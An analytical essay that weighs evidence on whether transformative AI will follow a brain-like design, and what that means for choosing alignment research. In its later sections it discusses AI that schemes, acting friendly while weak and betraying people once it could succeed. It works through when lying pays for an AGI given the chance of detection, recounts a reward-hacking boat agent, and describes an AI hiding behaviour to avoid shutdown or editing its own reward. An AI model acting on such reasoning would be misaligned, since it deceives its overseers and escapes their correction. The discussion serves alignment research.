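With one brain-inspired landmark out of six, the chance that the next one will be brain-inspired is 2/8, or 25%. The estimate rises to 3/8, or 38%, if multi-layer perceptrons also count as brain-inspired, and falls to 1/6, or 17%, if the count starts in 2010. These estimates cover only where ideas come from, not whether AI will resemble the brain.

The failures are also less independent than they look. One of Vicarious's founders had earlier co-founded Numenta, and SpiNNaker2 was part of the Human Brain Project. None of these projects had a complete theory of the cortex. If they all failed for that reason, the five failures together are hardly more informative than one.

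A method can gain or lose the label "neuroscience-inspired" after it succeeds. DeepMind connected experience replay with the hippocampus only in its second paper on the Atari program, which made neuroscience look more useful than it may have been. Conversely, most engineers who use convolution today probably think of it as mathematics rather than as an idea from neuroscience.

Another problem is that nobody has counted the failures. The Human Brain Project is famous partly because it was expensive, but thousands of ordinary machine learning ideas have failed unnoticed outside the laboratory. Suppose 4 of 200 brain-inspired ideas had become standard, compared with 100 of 10,000 other ideas. The other ideas would account for 25 times as many successes, yet a brain-inspired idea would have been twice as likely to succeed. These numbers are invented, and the true success rates could favour either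 group.

Much of the money for neuroscience-inspired AI went into neuromorphic chips. Their small market share is weak evidence about the brain's learning algorithm, because engineers mostly used the chips to run networks already trained by backpropagation.

### The hardware lottery

A method can also succeed because it suits the hardware and software of its time, even if other ideas are just as good. Hooker (2020) calls this the hardware lottery in a paper titled *The Hardware Lottery*.

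Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them because they have to fetch the numbers they multiply through a single narrow channel. In the 1980s, Hinton and others argued from biological evidence that neural networks would need massively parallel machines. Engineers built some specialised computers in that period, but according to Hooker they designed most of them for programs that reason by logical rules. The programming languages that AI students learned, LISP and Prolog, also suited logic much better than neural networks.

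Hardware well suited to neural networks eventually came from the video game industry. According to Hooker, Google used 16,000 processor cores for a 2012 network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Anyone who judged neural networks in 2000 by their record would have underrated them, partly because the machines of the time limited their performance. However, this example is selected for its later success, and most ideas that fail on the hardware of their day would presumably fail on better hardware too.

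The same effect could now be holding back alternatives to deep learning. When Hooker wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers preferred to optimise for methods that already had customers. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to help networks represent how the parts of an object fit together. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) also warns that chips designed for transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

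Hooker admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware, so anyone can blame the hardware lottery when a method fails. This excuse is especially hard for Byrnes to use, because he guesses that a single consumer graphics card could train a human-level AGI. If he is right, unsuitable hardware can't be the main reason nobody has built one. Hardware could still have had an indirect effect by attracting researchers to methods that gave quick results on GPUs.

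### How far the record should change a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Let B be the hypothesis that a brain-like design will win, in the sense that the first transformative AI will have one. Let E be the progress since 2012, nearly all of it from conventional deep learning. Then

P(B given E) = P(E given B) × P(B) / [P(E given B) × P(B) + P(E given not-B) × P(not-B)]

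P(B) is the prior, the probability someone gave B before considering the evidence. The result is the posterior, the probability they should give it afterwards. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

Suppose the prior is 0.30. If some other design will win, progress like that since 2012 was very likely, say 0.9. If a brain-like design will win, it was less likely, say 0.5. The posterior is

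(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.70) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 0.19

so the record lowers the probability by about a third. Now replace 0.5 with 0.8. The posterior becomes 0.24 / 0.87, or about 0.28, and the record has made almost no difference.

The main positions differ on this number. Someone might choose 0.5 because brain-derived methods that were going to win should already have shown some advantage, even in incomplete form. Someone else might choose 0.8 because the cortex's algorithm has never been available to try. On that view, Numenta and the others tested guesses about the algorithm, and conventional methods would have led the field since 2012 whichever design eventually wins. Byrnes reasons this way. Someone who expects engineers to reach a brain-like design by improving LLMs could choose 0.9 or higher, in which case the record is no evidence against B.

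The prior matters even more:

| Prior | Posterior if P(E given B) is 0.5 | Posterior if P(E given B) is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Someone who starts as confident as Byrnes can therefore accept the harsher reading of history and still think a brain-like design will probably win. That initial confidence has to come from other arguments, such as those about the uniformity of the cortex.

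Counting related failures separately can greatly overstate the evidence against B. Suppose each of five project failures was 0.7 times as likely if B is true as if it is false. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds of B by 0.7 five times, which lowers its probability from 0.30 to 0.07. If they all had the same cause, the factor applies only once, and the probability falls only to 0.23.

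If nobody has found the cortex's algorithm, the record of failures doesn't count against Byrnes's forecast, but his dates become harder to defend. Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that Alexander used, also applies to this search. If the search began with Hebb in 1949, 77 years ago, the chance of success within the next 25 years is 25/(77 + 25), or about 25%. If it began in earnest with Numenta in 2005, the chance is 25/46, or about 54%. Byrnes can reply that neuroscientists now have far better data and that computation is much cheaper, but the long search is still a reason to expect a later date than he does.

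### Birds and aeroplanes

People on both sides compare AI with the history of flight. IEEE Spectrum describes a common criticism that neuromorphic engineers are still copying flapping wings. According to this criticism, aviation progressed only after inventors gave up flapping and learned to use lift and thrust.

The Wright brothers' work only partly supports this account. As Byrnes points out, they studied soaring birds closely and left out the flapping. They took a method of control from birds. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards regain their balance in a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built gliders with wings that twisted. But they chose the shape of the wings by testing small models in a wind tunnel, and used an engine and propellers for thrust. Later designers replaced the twisting wing with hinged flaps, which do the same job.

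Orville Wright compared learning to fly from birds to learning magic from a magician, because someone who already knows the trick sees things that others miss. Gershman similarly objects that researchers can't tell which details of the brain to copy until they have a theory of what it computes.

Early aeroplanes stayed up and turned much as soaring birds do, but moved forward by different means. An AGI could likewise have a learning algorithm like the cortex's but no innate drives like an animal's, so a single judgement about whether it was "like a brain" would leave out a lot.

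Airships complicate the comparison further. They flew decades before aeroplanes and carried paying passengers first, but aeroplanes replaced them. The analogy doesn't show whether LLMs are more like airships, as a supporter of Byrnes could argue, or aeroplanes, as a supporter of scaling could.

Aircraft design differs from AI in its goal. Aircraft designers wanted to carry people and cargo over long distances, which no bird does, whereas people define AGI by its ability to do human intellectual work. An aeroplane that had to do everything a bird can, including landing on a twig and finding its own food, might need to be much more like a bird.

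### What experts expected

Past surveys give some idea of how well experts predict which methods will matter. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 2006 conference where organisers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 who answered, 16 thought people already did or would within ten years, while half said it would take at least a century or never happen. The pessimists have been closer to the truth about neuroscience so far, but AI has made rapid progress without that understanding.

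Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches might contribute most to machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list, which included these:

| Research approach | Share of respondents who chose it |
|---|---|
| The scientific study of thinking (cognitive science) | 47.9% |
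| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Designs that combine many mental abilities in one system | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Emulation of a whole brain | 29.0% |

The survey began in November 2012, soon after AlexNet's success in image recognition. Over the next decade, neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets together produced most of AI's progress. Respondents chose each of these three less often than neuroscience, though only about four more people chose neuroscience than neural networks.

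Calling these answers simply wrong would be unfair, because the question was about machines that can do most jobs, and the approaches that matter most for the last steps could differ from those that mattered for the first. The sample was also far from representative. Only 170 of the 549 people invited replied, and 72 of those had attended conferences on AGI. Of the AGI conference group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the highly cited AI researchers did. Müller and Bostrom found no other significant differences between the groups and attached little importance to the options on their list.

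More recent surveys usually ask whether current methods are enough. The best known is from AAAI (2025), a scientific society for AI researchers. According to van der Weij, 475 people answered, 67% of them academics and 19% company employees. Of the respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

This result gives little support to brain-like AI in particular. The Decoder reports that over 60% of respondents expected human-like reasoning to need systems that are at least half symbolic (based on rules for manipulating explicit symbols). That would take AI further from the brain's mechanisms in at least one respect. Alexander describes sceptics as disagreeing about how recent a common ancestor AGI will share with LLMs. LeCun expects AGI to come from a different branch of deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning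 with something else.

The AAAI survey is also old by the standards of the field. Its panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, before most of the gains from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It is unclear whether those gains count as scaling up an approach that was current at the time. Scepticism has continued, though. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes a long-running Stanford study that concluded in November 2026 that scaling was reaching its limits, ten days before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

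Company leaders are divided too. Fortune (2026) reports that in January Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI and LeCun said LLMs would never get there, while executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed. As Fortune (2025) notes, optimistic predictions help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computing. But LeCun now runs a company developing an alternative, and academics who can't afford to train the largest models have reason to hope that new ideas will matter more.

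CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, found a similar division when it surveyed 350 experts. Asked who would be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, 46% expected only a few actors, and 54% expected dozens of states and other groups. CFR suggests that the first group expects scaling to keep AI expensive, while the second expects breakthroughs to make it cheap. That is plausible, but respondents could also expect the ability to spread because ordinary chips get cheaper.

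### What would be stronger evidence

Evidence is strong if it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If the prior probability that a brain-like design will win is 0.30, an observation ten times as likely if it wins as if it doesn't would raise that probability to 0.81. The same ratio in the other direction would lower it to 0.04.

A learning algorithm taken from the cortex could be strong evidence about future AI systems, but it would have to beat conventional deep learning on many kinds of task, with equal data and computation, and keep its lead as researchers scaled it up. Researchers would also have to show that the lead disappeared when they replaced the brain-derived part with an ordinary one. This test matters because the Hierarchical Reasoning Model got most of its score from a method that engineers already had. The result would be more convincing if the system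 learned without text written by people or LLMs.

Byrnes has said that LLMs will never be able to carry out projects like founding a company, even with further training and better tools. An LLM would directly contradict him if it founded and ran a large business on its own, or learned one unfamiliar job after another without developers preparing data or practice environments for each. This would be less decisive if the system had acquired a learned critic and weights that kept changing during use, because he could then reasonably call it brain-like.

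Neuroscience could also provide strong evidence. If neuroscientists completed a theory of the cortex, and programs based on it did no better than deep networks of similar size, Byrnes would be wrong about why people are so capable. If the theory showed that the cortex approximates backpropagation in a large predictive network, Millidge would be largely right that AI researchers had already found the cortex's main principles.

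A long halt in the progress of LLMs would be harder to interpret. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.4 to LLMs reaching AGI first, 0.3 to a brain-like design and 0.3 to everything else. If they then rule out LLMs and nothing else changes, the other two probabilities rise to 0.5 each. The halt would show that something was missing, but not what it was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a more pessimistic possibility, that current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that could. In that case people would have to find those designs themselves, which could take much longer.

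Specific weaknesses of LLMs are also an uncertain guide to the next major change in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question how far the features missing from today's systems can predict that change. For example, critics once complained that LLMs couldn't reason through long problems, and developers greatly improved this ability by training the same kind of network to write out its reasoning. Continual learning might need an equally modest change, or it might need a new learning algorithm.

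Evidence for the two sides may arrive at different speeds. If LLMs are enough, they should keep taking over longer and less structured work, and the case for them will grow year by year. Byrnes expects much less warning. He allows for 30 person-years of work, which a team of 60 could do in six months. If he is right, the best evidence for his forecast may therefore arrive only months before superintelligence does.

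## What this means for choosing alignment research

Alignment researchers can't wait for decisive evidence about the design of future AI, because Byrnes forecasts that it may arrive only months before superintelligence. They have to choose now between studying LLMs, preparing for brain-like AGI, and doing work that would help with either. The choice matters if LLMs and brain-like AGI would be dangerous in different ways. Byrnes thinks they would be, because he expects their goals to come from different sources.

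### Why Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to be ruthless

In *Foom & Doom 2*, published in 2025, Byrnes asks why an AI that carries out an impressive plan chose those actions out of all the possible ones. For an LLM, he thinks the main reason is that a person would have written something similar in the same situation. Pretraining turns what a network observes directly into what it does, since a network that has learned to expect a certain word will write that word. People, by contrast, imitate when they want to, and on Byrnes's theory the wanting comes from innate drives. For example, someone may want to try skateboarding after an admired friend takes it up, but may avoid it if a despised acquaintance does.

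Byrnes illustrates how much LLMs depend on imitation with invented probabilities that a model will prove a difficult theorem. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after human-preference training and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Pretraining improves the probability by a factor of 10⁴⁷ and all the later training by a factor of 300, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement, measured in factors of ten. Byrnes concludes that later training mostly selects among behaviours the model learned from people. Even a little selection could do a lot of harm, though, if it favoured dishonest behaviours.

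Byrnes thinks LLMs get both their abilities and their good behaviour from imitating human writing. People who write kindly are seldom preparing to betray the reader, so an LLM that imitates them is seldom doing so either. A brain-like AGI would learn about people without copying them. In his example, a learner with no social instincts watches a man queue for ice cream and discovers that queuing leads to ice cream and that nobody objects. This is useful if the learner already wants ice cream, but it gives the learner no reason to care about the man or respect the queue. Byrnes expects such an AGI to scheme, acting friendly while it is weak and turning on people once it could succeed.

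Byrnes generalised the argument in February 2026 in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). Very few sequences of actions will build a company or found a new science, so an AI that does these things must have some way of finding them. Byrnes knows of only two ways that work. The AI can imitate people who already know how, or it can search for whatever actions will achieve its goal. Such a search gives no weight to anything the goal leaves out. He thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond existing human knowledge, so he expects that either another design will overtake LLMs or developers will make LLMs rely on search. In both cases he expects a ruthless AI unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

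This is also why he doesn't recommend sticking to LLMs for safety. Even if LLMs did reach AGI, he would expect them to invent the more dangerous design. He thinks developers could get them that far only by removing what now keeps them well behaved. But he isn't certain that LLMs will fall short, and supports research on the possibility that they won't.

### Objections to the argument

People pursue goals for years and most of them aren't sociopaths, which is a problem for the claim that the search for results makes a mind ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which evolution built into the human reward function. Several readers of the 2026 post suggested that an LLM could get the equivalent by imitating people, and then learn to pursue its human-like goals more effectively.

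Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs spend thousands of years sealed in a box with a virtual world and have to develop new sciences, as humanity did. They would need to keep changing their weights, and something would have to determine which new ideas they kept. Errors would pile up if they kept whatever seemed right. If they kept whatever worked instead, results would gradually replace human writing as the source of their behaviour, and the good influence of that writing would fade.

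One reader thought developers could prevent this by training the AI's character as long as it kept learning, and put the chance of success above 50%. People also interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes's box shows that something has to select the ideas, but not that the selection must ignore character. His argument is more convincing for an AI that learns for centuries without supervision than for one that a company tests and retrains every few months.

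Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, agrees that the two designs could differ greatly but expects many safety methods to work on both. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 2*, he names training on human preferences, interpretability (studying what happens inside a network) and control (limiting the harm an AI can do even if it is scheming). He also expects weaker versions of a new design to come first, probably with LLMs as components, which would give researchers time to adapt.

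Byrnes gives a good reason to doubt that human-preference training would work on brain-like AGI. The training gently corrects a model that already behaves much like a person, and developers usually penalise the model for moving far from its pretrained state. Without that penalty, an LLM may learn to produce nonsense that scores well, such as one word repeated many times. A brain-like AGI would have no human-like starting point to stay close to. It would also be much better at reinforcement learning, so a flawed reward would produce a capable agent with a strange goal instead of harmless nonsense. This reasoning doesn't apply to control, which already assumes that the AI may be hostile.

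Byrnes doubts that weaker, trusted AIs could supervise a stronger one that kept learning. If the stronger AI had spent six months building a company, a supervisor couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what that AI had learned. Checking one decision in a thousand might then take nearly as much work as redoing the project.

The evidence from LLMs supports him only in part. As he would predict, o3 sided more with its grader after more reinforcement learning, but those versions had no safety training. *How hard a problem is alignment* describes growing less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of LLMs and progress in aligning them, and guesses that 10 to 20% of the necessary work is done. Even if that is right, it offers little reassurance to someone who expects future AI to have a different design, because the reasons for it mainly concern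 LLMs.

### What to put in the reward function

Byrnes imagines a future team whose program has a slot labelled "reward function" and who don't know what to put there. Researchers now choose reward functions by trial and error. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The boat circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and scored more than it would have by finishing the race. The programmers could switch it off and change the reward. This approach stops working once an AI can foresee that people will switch it off, because it then has a reason to hide what it is doing.

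Punishing bad behaviour doesn't clearly solve this. Suppose a lie earns an AGI 2 points and costs it 10 if an inspector catches it. If the chance of detection is d, the expected gain from lying is

2 − 10d

which is positive whenever d is below 0.2. An AGI that can tell when inspectors are unlikely to notice does best by lying then and being honest otherwise. A penalty of 100 lowers the threshold to 0.02 but doesn't remove it.

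Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent does and what happens as a result. He thinks human social instincts work differently, because the steering subsystem also responds to thoughts, through the Thought Assessors. Someone who plans to cheat a friend can feel guilty before doing anything, even if nobody is watching. Byrnes guesses that the genome's recipe for compassion and respect for norms would fit in dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he wants to know what those lines are.

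In 2025 he proposed two such drives, which he calls Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward makes a person care about other people's feelings, and Approval Reward makes a person care about their opinions. He uses these drives to explain kindness and the enforcement of norms, but also dehumanisation and status-seeking, so neither is purely good.

The right reward function might still not be enough. A brain-like AGI would use a learned critic to choose between plans, and the critic only predicts reward. Normally the actual reward corrects the critic after a mistake. That correction comes too late if the AGI's mistake was to edit its reward function or release a copy of itself.

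Byrnes has two rough plans for alignment. One is to teach an AGI a concept such as "being helpful" from examples, and then attach high valence to it. But concepts become unclear in unusual cases. It is hard to say, for example, whether talking a believer in a false god out of the belief helps them, and an AGI that kept having new ideas would meet many such cases. The other plan is to give the AGI something like human social instincts. He thinks this could work in principle, since at least a few people turn out wise and kind. But he worries that these instincts work well only among beings of similar speed and power who live in the same society, and an AGI might think far faster than people and not need them. At the end of 2025, he thought both plans had severe problems, and he had no better one.

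An AGI with a good value might still design a successor that lacks it. One reader of *Foom & Doom 2* pointed out that an AI with an aversion to committing murder could build a successor without that aversion, whereas an AI that wanted people to live would want its successor to want the same. Greenblatt replied that someone who truly valued honesty and loyalty would try to pass them on if asked to. They disagree partly about what engineers could instil. A rule against certain acts could produce the same behaviour in tests as a real commitment, yet fail when the AI builds something new.

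### Who works on which problem

Most alignment researchers study LLMs. They include the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and independent groups such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. These researchers train models to behave well, test them for deception, examine their internal activity and design ways to monitor them. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* organises about 800 links to a year of work across the field.

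Very few people prepare for brain-like AGI. Byrnes cites a total of roughly $150 million a year for AGI safety worldwide, including the companies' own teams, and guesses that technical alignment work unrelated to LLMs gets well under 1% of it, or less than $1.5 million. The Astera Institute, a California research organisation, has funded his work since 2022. He planned to spend 2026 working towards either a solution, including draft code for reward functions, or a proof that none exists.

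He would like others to develop reward function design into its own field, because reinforcement learning researchers have mostly studied how to maximise a reward rather than what to reward. Existing ideas include rewarding curiosity, giving extra reward for progress (reward shaping), and inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). These ideas are limited. Standard reward shaping, for example, speeds up learning without changing which behaviour is best, so it doesn't help anyone decide what goals an AGI should have.

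Neuroscientists who study social behaviour contribute to alignment research, whether or not they aim to. Marblestone suggests in Asterisk that researchers compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts. Prairie voles, for example, form lasting pairs and meadow voles mostly don't. He also sees a possible research programme in Geoffrey Hinton's remark that maternal instinct lets a baby control a much more capable mother. But he warns that even a perfect account of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

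*My research agenda and work* (June 2026) describes an intermediate option, which is to try to predict how developers will add continual learning and executive function (the ability to manage one's own plans and attention) to LLMs, and to work out how to align the result. The author thinks LLMs extended in this way are the most likely route to an AI capable of taking over, but grants that something like Byrnes's scenario could happen first.

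Some alignment research should be useful whichever design leads to AGI. This includes building secure test environments, where an untrained AGI can learn without reaching the internet, and developing control methods, which don't depend on where an AI's goals came from. Interpretability is less certain to be useful. Byrnes supports it, but points out that a brain-like AGI would have millions of unlabelled concepts and keep changing them, and that a company that kept pausing its AGI to inspect it might lose to one that didn't.

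### The NeuroAI safety roadmap

*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), is the most thorough attempt to connect neuroscience with AI safety. The Amaranth Foundation, which funds longevity and neuroscience research, released it, and Marblestone is one of its 14 authors. The roadmap starts from the observation that people are the only known general intelligences, and that they explore safely, cope with unfamiliar situations and can cooperate. According to the authors' summary, it evaluates seven proposals using a 2018 DeepMind framework, which covers whether a system has the right aims, whether it behaves reliably in unfamiliar conditions, and whether people can monitor and correct it.

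| Proposal | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| Copy the senses | Find out why animal perception is hard to fool, and build that into AI |
| Build embodied digital twins | Train models on an animal's brain activity and behaviour, then give them a virtual body |
| Simulate brains in biophysical detail | Combine maps of wiring with recordings of activity |
| Improve cognitive architectures | Scale up psychologists' models of how people reason |
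| Train AI on brain data | Adjust networks so that they represent things more as people do |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Work out what brains learn to minimise or maximise |
| Share interpretability methods | Use neuroscientists' tools on AI, and the reverse |

The proposal to infer the brain's loss functions is the closest to Byrnes's programme. The roadmap excerpt in RealKM (2026) proposes using inverse reinforcement learning, comparisons between species, and networks trained on particular tasks. A well-known weakness of inverse reinforcement learning is that many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Someone who returns a lost wallet might care about the owner, want praise or fear punishment, and these motives would have very different effects in an AGI that nobody could punish. Researchers would therefore need evidence from brain circuits as well as from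 behaviour.

Several of the other proposals could be useful even if AGI isn't brain-like. An LLM developer, for example, could use better interpretability tools or more reliable perception straight away. The roadmap's breadth is also a weakness, because it includes detailed simulation, which has a poor record of producing anything useful for AI.

Two years later, the roadmap has had modest visible results. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco, was already interested, and its *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) included talks by two of the roadmap's co-authors, Mineault and Andrew Payne. It now reviews applications every quarter for its *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant*. One of its 2026 fellows, Ninon Lizé Masclef, is building a benchmark that measures how far an AI's representations are from those behind human visual imagination. The benchmark fits the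 roadmap's focus on brain data, but similar representations don't imply similar motives, so a good score would be little evidence about whether an AI is scheming. No leading AI company is known to have adopted a safety method from the roadmap.

*What AI can learn from hunger*, published in The Transmitter, draws a more specific lesson, that a few basic drives keep control of a much larger cognitive system. This is true of brains, and it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to control an AGI through its drives. But drives don't reliably achieve what they evolved for. People invented contraception and sweeteners, which satisfy the drives for sex and sugar without producing children or providing many calories. Marblestone also describes addiction as a failure of the brain's internal teaching.

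### An example of how to divide researchers

Even someone who thinks brain-like AGI is unlikely might choose to work on it, because so few people do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the most dangerous AI will be brain-like, and 50 people work on that case. There is an 80% chance that it will descend from LLMs, and 2,000 people work on that. Suppose also that returns fall in proportion to the number of people already working, so that doubling the number halves the value of one more. If p is the probability and n the number of people, the value of one more researcher is proportional to p/n:

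brain-like AGI: 0.20 / 50 = 0.004

LLMs: 0.80 / 2,000 = 0.0004

One more person is therefore worth ten times as much on the brain-like problem. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how fast returns fall. If returns fell only with the square root of n, the advantage would shrink from ten times to about 1.6 times. If they didn't fall at all, one more person would be worth four times as much on LLM work.

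The calculation also assumes that work done today will still be useful when brain-like AGI arrives. Strong LLMs might come first and do the research themselves. If they certainly will, and there is only a one-in-ten chance that today's work is still needed once they exist, the value of the brain-like work falls to 0.0004 and the advantage disappears. If they may not come first, part of it remains:

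| Chance that strong LLMs come first | Value of brain-like work, as a share of the original | Advantage over LLM work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10 times |
| 50% | 0.55 | 5.5 times |
| 90% | 0.19 | 1.9 times |
| 100% | 0.10 | none |

Someone whose 20% already allows for this possibility shouldn't apply the discount again.

Byrnes concedes that his programme would be unnecessary if prosaic AGI arrived within about five years. He also thinks LLM-based AGIs would go on to invent brain-like ones, which someone would still have to align. These views are compatible because the alignment problem could remain while AIs redid in a week the work that a few people had done on it in a decade. Someone who thinks AGI is already here, or only a year or two away, should therefore apply most of the discount.

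On the other hand, one in ten may be too low. AI has been most impressive where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can yet check a reward function that way. Judging the AIs' proposals might require human researchers who already understood the problem.

Progress per person also matters. Byrnes compared his alignment research in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He found it much harder than neuroscience, which has plenty of experimental data and questions that certainly have answers. If a researcher on the brain-like problem makes a fifth as much progress as one on LLMs, the tenfold advantage falls to twofold, and individual skills could easily matter more than that.

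The same assumptions also imply a best division of the whole field, at which one more researcher would add equal value in either area. With 2,050 researchers, that means 410 working on brain-like AGI if there is no discount, or 50, as at the start of the example, with the full one-in-ten discount. So the case for adding a few people is fairly strong unless someone is confident that LLMs will come first, but the case for moving a fifth of the field depends on nearly every assumption favouring Byrnes.

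Work that helps under both designs can compete with either specialty. Suppose it is half as effective as specialised work in each case, and 500 people do it. One more person would then add 0.5/500, or 0.001, which is 2.5 times what one more person would add to LLM work. The discount also affects this work less, because most of its value comes from the case in which LLMs matter.

### When research on the brain adds to the danger

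Studying the brain for safety could also help someone build a brain-like AGI sooner. Many neuroscientists want to improve AI's abilities. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), the report of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025, aims to fix AI's trouble with the physical world, its brittle learning and its heavy use of energy and data. If Byrnes is right about the cortex, success at this could leave less time for alignment.

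Differential technological development is the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. The policy assumes that people can often change the order in which technologies arrive, even if they can't prevent any of them.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that it is hard to tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. A missile shield looks defensive, but it could encourage the country it protects to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it might protect people from dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen recommends having independent evaluators assess technologies regularly.

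In 2023 Byrnes applied the policy to connectomics, the mapping of how the neurons in a brain connect. He wants scientists to understand the hypothalamus and brainstem, and especially how they produce social instincts, well before anyone understands the cortex. If they understood the cortex first, people would have a learning algorithm capable of AGI and no idea how to make it care about anyone. He thinks neuroscience is heading that way. Almost all researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning areas, and they ask how reward changes the brain rather than how the brain calculates reward. He also expects the cortex to be easier to understand because it is more uniform.

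He supports brain mapping because he expects it to help more with the drives. In a brain area that learns from scratch, a wiring map mostly records what one animal has learned, much as a list of an LLM's weights would, and reveals little about the learning rule. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the map shows the innate circuits themselves. There may be hundreds of these circuits, and scientists have studied few closely except those that matter for a disease, as hunger circuits do for obesity.

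The case for mapping the brain depends on how much more it speeds up understanding of human drives than of the cortex. Suppose that without new maps, people would understand the cortex in 15 years and human drives in 20. If maps shortened these times to 14 and 12 years, people would understand the drives two years before the cortex, but would have one year less to prepare. If maps instead saved three years on each, understanding of the drives would still come five years too late, and people would have three years less to prepare.

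The history of brain mapping gives Byrnes some support. In 2016 IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, began Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks, a programme to improve machine learning by studying the cortex's wiring. Its researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and recordings of its activity, but no widely used learning algorithm has come from the programme. That could change, since better AI might extract more from the same data.

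Wiring may also reveal less about drives than Byrnes hopes. The hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, chemical signals that can affect cells with no direct connection to the sender. Byrnes acknowledges this and would like maps that also show which cells make and detect these chemicals. Even with those maps, he expects scientists would need to do a lot of interpretation and further experiments.

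He sees a second benefit in the possibility of whole brain emulation, since people would know better what to expect from a copy of a known person than from a new kind of mind. He doubts emulation would come first, because researchers would probably learn enough along the way to build brain-like AGI. But if complete maps of human brains existed by then, the two might arrive close together.

Byrnes's plan to explain the steering circuits first is safer only if human intelligence comes mainly from the cortex. Marblestone thinks AI mainly needs better training signals. If he is right, the steering circuits are what AI is missing, and explaining them first would speed up progress on AI's abilities as well as its alignment.
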